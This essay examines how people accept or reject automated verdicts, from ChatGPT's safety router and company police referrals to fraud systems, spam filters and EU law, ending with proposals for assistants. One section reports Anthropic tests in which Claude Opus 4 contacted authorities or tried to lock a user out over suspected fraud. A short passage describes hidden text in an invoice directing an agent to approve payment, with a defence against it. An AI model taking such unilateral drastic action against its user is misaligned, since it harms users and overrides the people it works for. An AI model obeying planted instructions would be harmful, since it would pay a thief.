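Paying customers complained that they had chosen one model and got another without notice. One of them, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, called the menu for choosing models "basically UI theater". Others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. Users could not switch the router off, and a user who thought it had misjudged her could only reword her message.

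Turley replied that the aim was to give answers in line with OpenAI's published rules. The company gave itself 120 days to improve the system, and a note reading "Used GPT-5" later appeared under some of the affected replies, according to *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The note addressed the secrecy but did not give users any more choice.

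A more serious objection is that the router could fail the people it was supposed to help. In another forum thread, *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, one user credited ChatGPT with saving their life twice. They wrote that since about August, when they tried to confide in it, it kept giving them numbers for crisis lines they had already tried and found cold. This is one person's account and can't be checked, but someone with that history could plausibly stop talking about suicidal thoughts altogether.

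The case for routing is at least as serious. In the first thread, another user argued that GPT-4o had encouraged dangerous and delusional behaviour. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI had admitted its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. People in distress may talk for hours. A user could die if the system misses a crisis, which is much worse than the annoyance a needless switch usually causes. TechCrunch reported that many experts and users welcomed the safety features.

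A person may enjoy a chatbot conversation that feeds her delusions and resent any interruption. Her complaint would then give OpenAI very little evidence about whether the switch was right. But a company could use this argument to dismiss every complaint, including the justified ones. To find out whether the switches were right, researchers would need to know how people fared after the router made them, for instance whether they sought help or just left.

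There is little representative evidence on routing. In February 2026 Pew Research Center found that one in ten US adults used chatbots for emotional support. That is far more people than complained on forums, but the figure doesn't show what they would want ChatGPT to do when a conversation becomes distressing.

### Claude Opus 4 and the drug trial

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a report on its safety tests. In one test, the model alerted the authorities that someone was using it unethically. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, then wrote in a post reproduced by BGR that if the model thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out of computer systems.

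Many people took this to describe a product that would inform on its customers. One AI developer called the statements by Anthropic's safety staff "absolutely crazy", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities*. Bowman deleted the post and said that the behaviour wasn't a new feature and couldn't happen in normal use. It had appeared in tests that combined unusual instructions with unlimited access to tools.

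The critics' worry was reasonable, even though they were reacting to something that had not happened to any user and the loudest of them worked in or around AI. A folder of suspiciously neat trial results could be evidence of fraud, or it could be data that someone made up to test a spreadsheet. A human employee could ask a colleague which it was before calling a regulator, and would have to answer for a false accusation.

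Faked trial data can kill patients, and most people would admire an employee who exposed the fraud. An assistant that noticed it and kept formatting the trial's tables would be helping to hide it. The assistant could instead refuse to continue and tell the user why. That way it would not take part in the fraud or rely on its own judgment to accuse anyone.

Fortune (2025) defended Anthropic for publishing the tests and asked whether the backlash would make other companies less open. That would harm users, because they can't object to behaviour that companies don't disclose.

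### When companies contact the police

In the cases that have since reached the police, company staff made the decision. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process:

1. Software flags conversations that may break the rules or point to violence.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged messages in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on.
3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against set criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
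4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

In 2025 OpenAI said that, to respect users' privacy, it did not automatically refer cases of self-harm to the police. Users can appeal a ban.

Many Canadians thought this process had already failed once. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account over possible violence. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff considered telling the police but decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 its owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers in 2025 had not found "credible and imminent planning". She said the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because people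 may not mention a target, a weapon and a date, and would now refer the same account to the police. She also said the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the shooter's name.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. But the ban protected OpenAI's service without protecting anyone in the town, and the police didn't hear about the flagged chats until after the shooting.

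After the shooting, many Canadians wanted AI companies to have a duty to report. In a March 2026 poll by the Angus Reid Institute (2026), 32% said the companies should have to report activity that was "potentially illegal", and another 45% said only if it was illegal, for a total of 77%. The question covered any kind of illegal activity, however minor. The Logic (2026), a Canadian business publication, also found 77% support among its subscribers for mandatory reports of suspected imminent violence. Its subscribers aren't a representative sample, and nearly all of them also had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy.

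Americans seem to lean the other way when asked to choose between privacy and helping the government. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June poll of 1,003 adult citizens, 62% said technology companies had a greater obligation to protect customers' data, and 20% said they had a greater obligation to cooperate against terrorism and crime. These results are compatible with the Canadian ones, because a person can want her data kept from the government in general and still want a company to call the police about a man who has bought a gun and named a school. None of these questions included information on how often such reports would be wrong.

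OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day among hundreds of millions of users. The company says they are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it didn't say how many led to an arrest or which countries they went to. In one case that OpenAI cited, the authorities accuse a Brazilian farmer of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil. He was released in August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

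Anthropic has made similar reports. In August a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police. He later said he had been joking, and by early September he had not been arrested or charged. Futurism's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) describes a second case, in which a Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Software flagged the chat, an employee judged the threat credible, and the state charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she had been using Claude like a diary.

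Many people confide in chatbots. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated their conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. A survey by DuckDuckGo, which markets itself on privacy and so has an interest in the result, found that a third of AI users had told a chatbot things they kept from other people (DuckDuckGo's *Survey*). If users learned that a reviewer might read a dark joke and call the police, some would stop confiding, including people who would have calmed down by talking.

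Therapists face the same problem. In most US states, a therapist who believes a patient intends to kill someone must or may break confidentiality to protect the victim. Few people think this makes therapy illegitimate, and it is hard to see why a company that reads an equally explicit plan should stay silent. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask what he meant, and normally explains the limits of confidentiality at the start, while a company's reviewer has only a transcript.

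Real attackers are so rare that mistakes are hard to avoid. Suppose that 20 of 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a company reports 15 of them along with one in a million of everybody else. It would then report about 115 people, of whom 100 were harmless. If the police knocked on doors and asked a few questions, many people would think this was justified to reach 15 would-be killers. The reports would be much harder to defend if the police sent armed officers each time. The company decides whether to make a report but has little say in how the police respond.

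*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a consultant's blog post from 1 December 2026, accepts that Anthropic may have been right to call the police in both cases, but objects that the company hasn't published its threshold or explained who applies it and how quickly. The man in San Francisco wrote his messages on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic contacted the police the following Tuesday. In that case, the company was also judging a threat against its own chief executive. It had reason to be nervous, since a few days later guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed, though this seems to have been a separate incident.

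Anthropic also refused to show the police the San Francisco messages, citing internal policy, according to a highly critical article in The American Prospect. This kept the man's words private but left officers with little evidence for deciding whether he had been joking. The Brazilian farmer and the woman in Florida can at least dispute the evidence in court. Without a charge, the man in San Francisco has no such hearing, and an appeal to Anthropic could restore his account but not withdraw the report.

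## Which explanations fit all the cases

There are six possible explanations for why people accept some verdicts and fight others. People may accept a verdict because the question has an objective answer, because they agree with the outcome, or because the verdict protects them without accusing them. They may also accept it because they asked for it, because it is mild or easy to reverse, or because they trust whoever runs the system. Each explanation fits some of the eight cases but fails on at least one. Fraud takes two rows in the table because card payments and benefit claims turned out so differently.

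| Case | Can people check the verdict? | Do those affected share the standard? | Who bears a mistake? | Who asked for the verdict? | Force | Can it be reversed? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing warnings | Usually | Yes | User or listed site | Nobody; on by default | Warning | Yes, by clicking through | Most people turned back |
| Card payments | Yes, by the customer | Yes | Customer and shop | The bank | Block | Usually in minutes | Annoyance; some used another card |
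| Benefit fraud (MiDAS) | Wages yes, intent rarely | Broadly | Claimant | The agency | Repayment and penalties | Often took years | Lawsuits |
| Gmail and campaign email | Partly | No | Sender and recipient | Nobody; built into Gmail | Hiding | Yes, if the recipient looks | Senders sued; recipients' views unclear |
| Removal of posts | Sometimes | Often not | Author and readers | The platform | Removal | Sometimes, on appeal | Approval followed agreement |
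| Meta's fact-checks | Often | Not on politics | Author | Meta | Label and less reach | Label yes, lost audience no | Many heeded labels; critics alleged censorship |
| Grok's fact-checks | Often | Partly | Author and misled readers | A user | Answer | Readers can ignore it | Heavy use, often on politics |
| Political answers | Facts yes, values no | No | Reader, and the side treated unfairly | A user | Answer | Readers can ignore it | Both parties saw a left slant |
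| Assistants judging users | Age yes, intent rarely | More on violence than on distress | User and possible victims | The company | Refusal to police report | From easily to never | Users complained; polls backed reporting |

The last column mixes clicks, lawsuits and survey answers, so it can't support a precise ranking. With so few rows and so many possible causes, an explanation can also fit by chance, so the cases where it fails are more informative.

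### Objective answers

The usual view is that people accept machines' judgments on malware and fraud but reject them on politics, mostly because they see malware and fraud as more objective matters. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments, with more than 56,000 participants, that support this view. In the advertising test, people clicked on a human's dating advice about four times as often as on an algorithm's.

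Benefit fraud doesn't fit the explanation that people accept an AI's judgment when the question is objective. Whether a man earned wages in the second week of March is a very objective question, and a payslip would settle it. Michigan's claimants still went to court, because the system got the answer wrong and charged them money as a result. An objective question only makes an AI's judgment more acceptable if the AI answers correctly or someone else can correct the answer.

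The Gmail dispute is a different kind of failure. Complaint rates and spamtrap hits are measurable, which makes the filter's task look objective, but measuring them doesn't give people a shared standard for acting on them. The parties could agree on every number and still disagree about whether a campaign may email people who never signed up.

A political subject alone doesn't make people reject an AI's judgment either. Many people ask Grok about politics, and volunteers on X approve political notes that they know AI wrote. But the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes an experiment in two countries in which AI fact-checks worked mostly for progressives, while in Hegemann's experiment they worked on Republicans. The two experiments used different posts, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

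How objective a task seems also depends on what people believe about machines. In another experiment by Castelo and colleagues, people relied less on an algorithm's forecast of a stock index when they read that feelings drive stock prices than when they read that numerical indicators do. The difference disappeared among participants who had also read that algorithms can make art and recognise emotions. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that trust in fact-checks depended on how far the interface brought to mind positive beliefs about machines.

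### Agreement with the outcome

Agreement has the best experimental evidence. Pan and colleagues report that it alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in perceived legitimacy in the Facebook study. That is a lot for one variable in a survey, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Whether a decision favours them also matters to people who imagine being judged, as *For Me or Against Me?* found for both human managers and AI. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that an algorithm had passed or failed them for a qualification that gives access to better-paid tasks. Passing made the algorithm seem fairer to workers by a larger margin than learning that it made similar errors across demographic groups. People can therefore see a biased algorithm that favours them as fairer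 than an unbiased one that doesn't.

Malware warnings are hard to explain by saying that people accept verdicts that match what they want. Someone who clicks a link wants to see the page, yet in 2013 more than three in four people turned back when warned. They may have wanted even more to avoid a virus, in which case they agreed with the warning. But if we infer what people wanted from what they accepted, this explanation fits any result and can't predict which verdicts people will accept. To test it, researchers would have to ask people what they want before showing them the verdict.

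The experiments by He and colleagues are also a problem for the theory, because people on average moved towards a chatbot's verdict even when it leaned the other way politically. They were judging whether something was true, whereas the Facebook participants were judging whether a post should come down, and a stranger's decision gives them little reason to change their minds about that. So agreement probably matters more for decisions about what to do than for verdicts on facts.

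Party loyalty still affects how people receive facts. The Institute for Public Relations summarises an experiment in which 645 Americans read a false post about Democrats or Republicans and then a correction. People found a correction less credible when it cleared the other party of something bad.

### Protection and accusation

An explanation based on protection handles fraud well, because cardholders grumble about checks that protect them and claimants sue over accusations.

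*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this on 3,930 people from a random sample of the German population. Each person read about one decision each in banking, employment, criminal justice and unemployment support. Some decisions helped people, such as offering jobseekers training, and others punished them, such as cutting their benefits. Participants rated the helpful decisions as fairer in employment and unemployment support, but not in banking. These differences were small, and whether an algorithm decided alone mattered more. When an algorithm made a recommendation and a human made the final decision, participants rated this about as fair as a mainly human decision.

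ChatGPT's safety router fits this explanation worst. OpenAI meant it to protect users in distress, and being routed didn't imply wrongdoing, but some of the people it was protecting were furious. Adults whom the age-prediction software misclassified as teenagers also got protection they hadn't wanted.

Conversely, most Canadians in the Angus Reid poll wanted AI companies to report illegal activity, which means accusing users. Nearly every accusation protects somebody, and most people answering a poll expect to be among those protected. The claimant's case differs from the cardholder's mainly in who is harmed if the accusation is false.

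### Having asked for the verdict

Asking for a judgment is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting it. Grok's users ask for its verdicts, which may be why so many people who dislike fact-checkers use it. But hardly anyone asks for a browser warning, and people heed those. ChatGPT's customers chose the product and often pay for it, yet they still resent its refusals.

Control over what happens after the verdict may matter more. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict how many bicycles a city would rent out in a given hour, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. They could work alone or rely on a model that was off by 80 bicycles on average, when average demand was 190. The share who chose the model rose from 51.1% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged to 73.9% when they could adjust each one by up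 to 50 bicycles. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference. An earlier paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had found the same effect of letting people adjust predictions.

Forecasting bicycle rentals is very different from having a post removed, and these participants could correct only their own forecasts. When a decision also affects other people, not everyone can have the final say. Support for personal control is also limited. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) cites a survey of 983 American internet users in which only 52.4% preferred a personal setting to a platform-wide rule for hate speech.

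### Mild and reversible verdicts

People do prefer milder action. Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh (2023), in *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search*, asked 398 US adults what search engines should do about results that might be misleading. Informing users had 84% support, moving the results down the page had 64%, and removing them had 58%. Support fell most between informing users and making the results harder to find, but a majority still supported removal, the most forceful option.

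Political answers fit this explanation worst. A chatbot's answer is about as mild as a verdict can be, because it removes nothing and anyone can ignore it. Such answers still led to a presidential order and a letter from Missouri's attorney general. A slanted paragraph about Trump is a mild verdict for each reader, but politicians worry about the same slant reaching millions of voters, most of whom won't check it.

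The evidence on reversibility appears to conflict. Offering redress or an appeal made little difference in the welfare and TikTok experiments. But *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

Part of the answer may be that people distinguish a remedy that works from one that is only promised. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes an experiment in which a group could correct or appeal an algorithm's division of tasks, and doing so made the result seem fairer. It also describes a study in which social media users who had appealed against moderation complained of unclear instructions, no access to a human and, in some cases, no reply. People who have had that experience are likely to expect little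 when they are told they can appeal.

### Trust in the operator

Google runs both Safe Browsing and Gmail's spam filter, and the same people use them on the same computers, but only the spam filter has produced a long partisan fight. Trust in Google therefore can't explain the difference.

People's views of the gatekeeper do matter within individual cases. Urman and colleagues found that people who trusted search results less were more likely to oppose moderation of them, as were more conservative users. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* (2025) reports interviews in which users doubted both a platform's accuracy and its motives, and some stopped using its moderation tools or left the platform. In the *@Grok Is This True?* experiment, reactions split by party when Grok was named but not when Perplexity was.

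People may fall back on their opinion of the operator when they can't judge the verdict themselves. Someone who sees a misspelt bank address doesn't need to trust Google to accept its verdict, but someone wondering why a candidate's email is in spam has little to go on besides their opinion of Google. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied both how easily people could check a verdict and who issued it.

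### The smallest combination that works

Two things together cover the table: how many of the people affected think a verdict is wrong, and what a wrong verdict costs them once they have used whatever remedy they really have. As a rule of thumb:

objection ≈ share who think the verdict is wrong × what it costs them

The first term includes people who dispute the facts or the standard. It stays small when the questions are objective and the gatekeeper is accurate, and grows when people distrust the operator. The second term is smaller when the verdict can be reversed, and also when someone asks for the verdict and can ignore it.

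The fraud cases show why both terms are necessary. The first term was high for both card payments and MiDAS, since most of the flags were wrong. But a customer might clear up a declined payment in 10 minutes, while a two-year dispute over a MiDAS flag lasts about 100,000 times as long, not counting the money involved.

Grok's political verdicts also provoke plenty of disagreement, but a wrong one usually does little harm to the person who asked. Removing a post harms its author more, and people disagree about many removals. Community Notes reduces both the disagreement and the harm, since notes appear only when people with different viewpoints approve of them, and on Meta's platforms a note doesn't reduce a post's reach. The old fact-checking labels caused more of both. Gmail's filter can make one recipient miss an email, but it can lose a political party perhaps millions of dollars, so it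 is unsurprising that the party sued.

The political answers fit the rule only if a person's losses include what they think their side loses. This makes the rule less tidy and harder to test, because almost any loss can be counted as a loss to one's side.

The two terms rest on very different evidence. For the first, several experiments assigned outcomes at random and measured people's reactions, so we can be fairly confident that disagreement lowers perceived legitimacy. Most participants were bystanders or were imagining themselves in a situation, but one experiment, also in *For Me or Against Me?*, used a real though trivial decision about the participants. In it, 218 students were told that they had to do five extra rounds of a tedious clicking task. They thought the decision fairer when it came from an AI than from a research assistant, and those who thought it fairer did better in the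 final round.

The evidence for the second term comes mainly from comparing cases that differ in many ways. Banks, unlike benefit agencies, compete for customers. Cardholders are on average better off than people who have just lost their jobs. MiDAS's accusations also came in the name of the state, and may have hurt more than the same accusations from a company. Any of these could explain part of the difference. The German and welfare experiments point in the expected direction, but nobody in them lost money. No one has tested whether the two terms multiply or add.

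Some objections don't fit the rule. Nearly three-quarters of Americans in the Pew survey wanted AI to have no role in advising people about their faith, and it is hard to see what wrong verdict they had in mind. Critics who think a few companies shouldn't control political email would object even if the filter never made a mistake.

### Verdicts that nobody notices

A rival explanation is that people mostly accept verdicts they don't notice. When a filter hides something by mistake, users can't see the mistake, so they don't complain. On this view, people who seem to accept a verdict often just don't know about it.

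People can be influenced by sorting they don't notice. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that a post's position in Reddit's popular feed strongly affected whether participants picked it, though they rarely gave position as a reason. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020) describes an early study in which 62.5% of participants didn't know that software selected the posts in their Facebook feed and assumed that friends and family were hiding posts from them. Learning the truth could make people angry about what they had missed, according to *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020). That paper's participants were comparatively aware of YouTube's recommendations, so such widespread ignorance may be less common now.

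The rival account explains why Gmail's users don't complain better than any other explanation in the table. It may also explain why few people complain about posts that platforms remove before they see them. But it works only for gatekeepers that hide things, so it can't explain the cases of malware warnings, which fill the whole screen, declined cards, or the people who seek out Grok.

People sometimes keep accepting a feed's choices even when they think it has made them miss posts. *Friend Network as Gatekeeper* (2020) cites a survey in which more than 60% of respondents thought this had happened with friends' posts on Facebook but still believed in the algorithm.

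To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to show people what they have been missing. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) did something similar when it had young adults compare a feed built to maximise engagement with one they had curated themselves. They saw the first as biased and one-sided. A test for email could go like this:

1. Give every participant a switch that turns the spam filter off.
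2. Tell one randomly chosen group nothing more, tell a second how many messages the filter hid last month, and show a third the full list, including the scams it caught.
3. After a month, count how many people in each group have switched the filter off, and ask whether the company should be running one.

Everyone needs the switch because having a control can please people even when the control does nothing. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) cites a study in which people with fake controls were more satisfied with their news feeds.

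If the group with the full list switched the filter off far more often than the others, much of the earlier acceptance probably came from not knowing what the filter did. Similar rates would suggest that people accept the filter knowing roughly what it does. Participants who find an email they wanted on the list would be the most informative. If they retrieve it, complain, and leave the filter on, they still accept the filter after learning that it made a mistake.

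## What AI assistants and agents should and should not decide

A spam filter could be deciding things it shouldn't even if people would leave it on after seeing every mistake it made. Leaving it on would show that they see it as legitimate, but whether it has the right to decide needs a separate argument. European law supplies part of that argument by limiting automated decisions mostly according to how much they affect a person, and less according to whether the subject is fraud, health or politics.

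### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. According to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, an organisation may still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented.

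The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that organisations using an exception must still protect people's rights, for instance by letting them ask for a human to step in. When the exception is consent or a contract, Article 22 requires organisations to offer that option and to let people give their side and contest the decision.

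A European version of MiDAS would fall under Article 22, because MiDAS demanded money from people and could take their wages. Closing someone's bank account probably would too. An email filter or a "disputed" label almost certainly wouldn't, because a missing email or an unwanted label rarely does that much harm.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it doesn't apply to fraud findings that a clerk reviews and approves. Regulators don't count approval without review as human involvement, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when lenders rely on it heavily. But a clerk who reviews each case conscientiously can still apply a bad rule, as Michigan's investigators did.

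### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the rules on data. It would have changed Article 22 so that it no longer read as a general ban, and made automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, criticised the change. The exceptions could stay much the same either way, but a ban makes it clearer that a company has to justify automating a decision. The EU's data protection authorities asked for clearer wording, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

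National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, restored the ban in their April 2026 draft. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), they kept one of the Commission's changes, under which automating a decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then automate its loan decisions without showing that its staff couldn't handle them. Under a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), companies should also choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods.

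This leaves "necessary" with much less meaning, since a human could make almost any decision that software makes about a customer. The customer's main protection would then be her right to have a human review the decision.

EU law has not changed yet. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments settled their position in October and that talks can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own. In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* (in Swedish) that Parliament had paused its discussions because its largest group was divided. Britain has already replaced Article 22 with four new articles, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. These generally allow automated decisions as long as people can find out about them, contest them and get a human to intervene,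 and they keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act requires a platform to give a user specific reasons when it removes their post, shows it to fewer people, stops it earning money or suspends their account. These include the facts the platform relied on, the law or house rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives users of all but the smaller platforms at least six months to appeal for free. Qualified staff must supervise these appeals, and platforms can't decide them by automation alone.

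So software may make the first decision alone, but a person has to take part in deciding an appeal. This is practical because there are more posts than any staff could read. However, it relies on authors to appeal, and few of the people MiDAS accused did. Many of them never saw a notice, which is the problem Article 17 addresses.

The DSA doesn't treat email services as online platforms, so its duty to handle appeals doesn't apply to them. A European political party with a complaint like the RNC's about Gmail couldn't rely on that duty.

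### A boundary for each kind of judgment

Neither law specifies what an assistant should do with a false article about vaccines or an argument about abortion. The boundaries proposed here depend on whether the people affected agree on the standard used to judge the content, and on how much a mistake would harm them.

| Kind of judgment | What the assistant may do | What it should leave to a person |
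|---|---|---|
| Threats the user also wants to keep out | Block them, if she can see and undo it | Permanent deletion |
| Factual claims | Give the evidence and how strong it is | Whether to read, believe or share the claim |
| Questions of value | Set out the main positions | The answer |
| Serious verdicts about someone | Gather evidence and take brief precautions | The finding and any penalty |
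| What the user prefers to see | Apply filters she has set | Filters for anyone else |

Blocking needs both conditions in the first row. When people don't share the standard, every block favors one side, even if they can easily recover what was hidden. And even a filter that everyone wants will permanently lose some of their honest messages if they can't undo a block.

An agent should let users undo a block by listing what it has blocked, keeping each item for about a month, and restoring it in one step. A spam folder alone is not enough, because most people seldom open it. If the agent blocks ten messages a week, the user can read the whole list in a minute, but if it blocks 400, it should put the ones it was least sure about at the top, because most of the mistakes will be among them.

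The law makes some exceptions to all this. A company has to remove images of child abuse whatever its users prefer.

### Facts and values

When an assistant checks a factual claim, it should say what the evidence shows and how sure it is, and leave the claim visible. If the evidence clearly refutes the claim, the assistant should say it is false. Readers may still need to compare the verdict with the claim, because chatbots and professional fact-checkers often disagree.

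An experiment on reporting illegal posts somewhat supports showing people evidence instead of only a verdict. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people go through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and choose which provision each illegal post broke. One group had no help. A second saw a single provision suggested by an AI, with a short reason. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers made the AI wrong about one of the illegal posts for both groups that had help.

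When the AI was wrong, people who had seen arguments on both sides chose more accurately than those who had seen a single suggestion. The single suggestion saved time when it was right, but it didn't improve the explanations people wrote in their reports, and could make them worse than explanations written without help.

The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time. If an assistant were wrong only once in 50 answers, its users would have to read arguments on both sides of all 50 to avoid one mistake. A sensible assistant would give a short answer with its main source when the evidence is clear, and set out the arguments when it isn't. The experiment involved choosing between legal provisions, which is a different task from judging whether a news story is true, so researchers should repeat it with news.

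An assistant should also word uncertainty carefully. In the chatbot experiments, the verdict "unverifiable" with no explanation sometimes made people trust true headlines less. For the food additive article, an assistant could say that two small studies found a link and a larger one didn't, which would help readers weigh the evidence themselves.

Most of the big AI companies already tell their assistants to set out the arguments on questions of value without choosing between them. This is the right default, partly because nobody could show that an assistant's opinion on abortion was a mistake, so no appeal could correct it. And because a few companies' models advise so many people, a slight lean in one of them could change more opinions than any newspaper columnist does. The assistant should still answer factual questions that bear on a moral one, such as how many abortions take place after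 20 weeks, and should give the best case for one side if a user asks for it.

On some moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, an assistant doesn't need to present both sides. The safest way to identify these questions is to ask whether any sizeable group of people would defend the other answer after thinking about it. Sizeable groups would defend either answer on euthanasia, so an assistant should present both sides.

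### Serious verdicts about a person

If a person could lose money she needs, her job, an account she depends on, or her freedom because of an AI's verdict, a human should review it before any penalty takes effect. Someone who has lost her house can't get it back by appealing months later. The reviewer needs the evidence, enough time, and the authority to reject both the verdict and the rule behind it.

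Human review won't always make decisions more accurate. In the lie detection experiment, people who saw the better detector's verdicts did worse than the detector alone. The case for review is instead that a reviewer can ask the person what happened, notice that a rule makes no sense, and answer for the result. Where false accusations do great harm, review is worth having even if some guilty people go free.

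Human review also costs less than one might expect. Of the cases that Michigan later reviewed, MiDAS had decided 40,195 without any human involvement. If staff had spent an hour on each at $50 an hour, the cost would have been about $2 million, a tenth of what the state later paid to settle one of the lawsuits. But the money would have been wasted unless reviewers could reject the averaged wages.

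Some cases can't wait for a person to review them. A bank may have to stop a transfer within seconds, and a company may have to suspend an account that someone is using to plan an attack. Software can take such precautions if they expire unless a person confirms them, perhaps within a day. But a person should always decide whether to report someone to the police, because nobody can undo a visit from armed officers.

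### Filters people set for themselves

People should be able to have a filter hide whatever they like from them. A woman who has just had a miscarriage may want to see no email about babies for six months. She agrees with the filter's standard because she wrote it, and she doesn't owe anyone a justification for it.

An AI agent should wait for a user's instruction before it filters her messages, and not infer one from her habits. Someone who skips her political party's emails for three weeks may be on holiday. The filter must apply only to her own inbox. A parent who filters a teenager's messages, or an employer who filters the staff's, is making decisions for other people and needs a better reason than preference.

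### Five messages in one inbox

Suppose a woman who runs a bakery has an agent that sorts her email and pays routine invoices. Five messages arrive one morning.

The first message imitates her bank and links to a fake login page. The agent should quarantine it without asking, because she certainly doesn't want it, and include it in that day's list. If she tries to restore it, the agent can show her the link's address next to her bank's real one.

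The second is a fundraising email from a political party. The agent can check whether she signed up, but it can't know whether she still wants the emails. It should leave the email in the inbox and ask her once whether to keep them, collect them into a weekly digest or unsubscribe, much as Google's 2022 pilot asked recipients. It should ask the same about emails from a shoe shop. If she tells it to hide one party's emails and keep the other's, it should obey, because the filter is hers. But if the donation link leads to a copy of the party's website, the message is phishing and belongs in quarantine with the first.

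In the third, her uncle forwards an article claiming that vaccines cause autism. The agent should deliver it without a label, because she didn't ask for her relatives' letters to be marked. If she asks whether the claim is true, the agent should say that it is false and that large studies in several countries have found no link. The case is harder if she reads the article and tells the agent to cancel her daughter's vaccination appointment. The agent should then tell her briefly what the evidence shows, and cancel the appointment if she still wants it to. It should bring up the evidence unasked only because she is about to act on the claim.

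The fourth message is from a friend who explains why she has changed her mind about abortion. The agent has nothing to check or block, but many agents shorten messages for busy people. If one cut the friend's main argument to half a line, or ranked her message below a parcel notice, it would be making a judgment that nobody could see. The agent should summarise the argument in a way the friend would recognise and add no rebuttal.

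The fifth is an invoice for £1,840 from the bakery's flour supplier, with new bank details. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have broken into its email account. If it was a thief, the message still comes from the supplier's address and will pass the usual checks on the sender. The agent should hold the payment and ask her to phone the supplier on the number from an older invoice, because an email reply might go to the thief.

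If the call takes ten minutes of her time, worth perhaps £5, it is worth making whenever the chance of fraud is above 5 ÷ 1,840, or about 0.3%. A chance that small is enough to justify delaying a payment but far too small to justify an accusation. The agent should therefore tell her that the bank details have changed, not that her supplier is a fraudster, and it shouldn't report the supplier to anyone.

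A thief could also hide text in the invoice instructing the agent to treat it as approved. The rule that holds payments to new accounts should therefore be ordinary code that the language model can't override.

### Four objections

People can accept wrong verdicts and reject right ones, such as a correct label on an article about vaccines. A company could pass a popularity test by hiding its mistakes or flattering its users. The boundaries avoid some of this problem because they depend on whether people share a standard, not whether they like each result. Two people can agree that phishing should be blocked and still be annoyed when the filter catches an honest message. Companies should also have outsiders check random samples of what their systems block, including items that nobody complained about.

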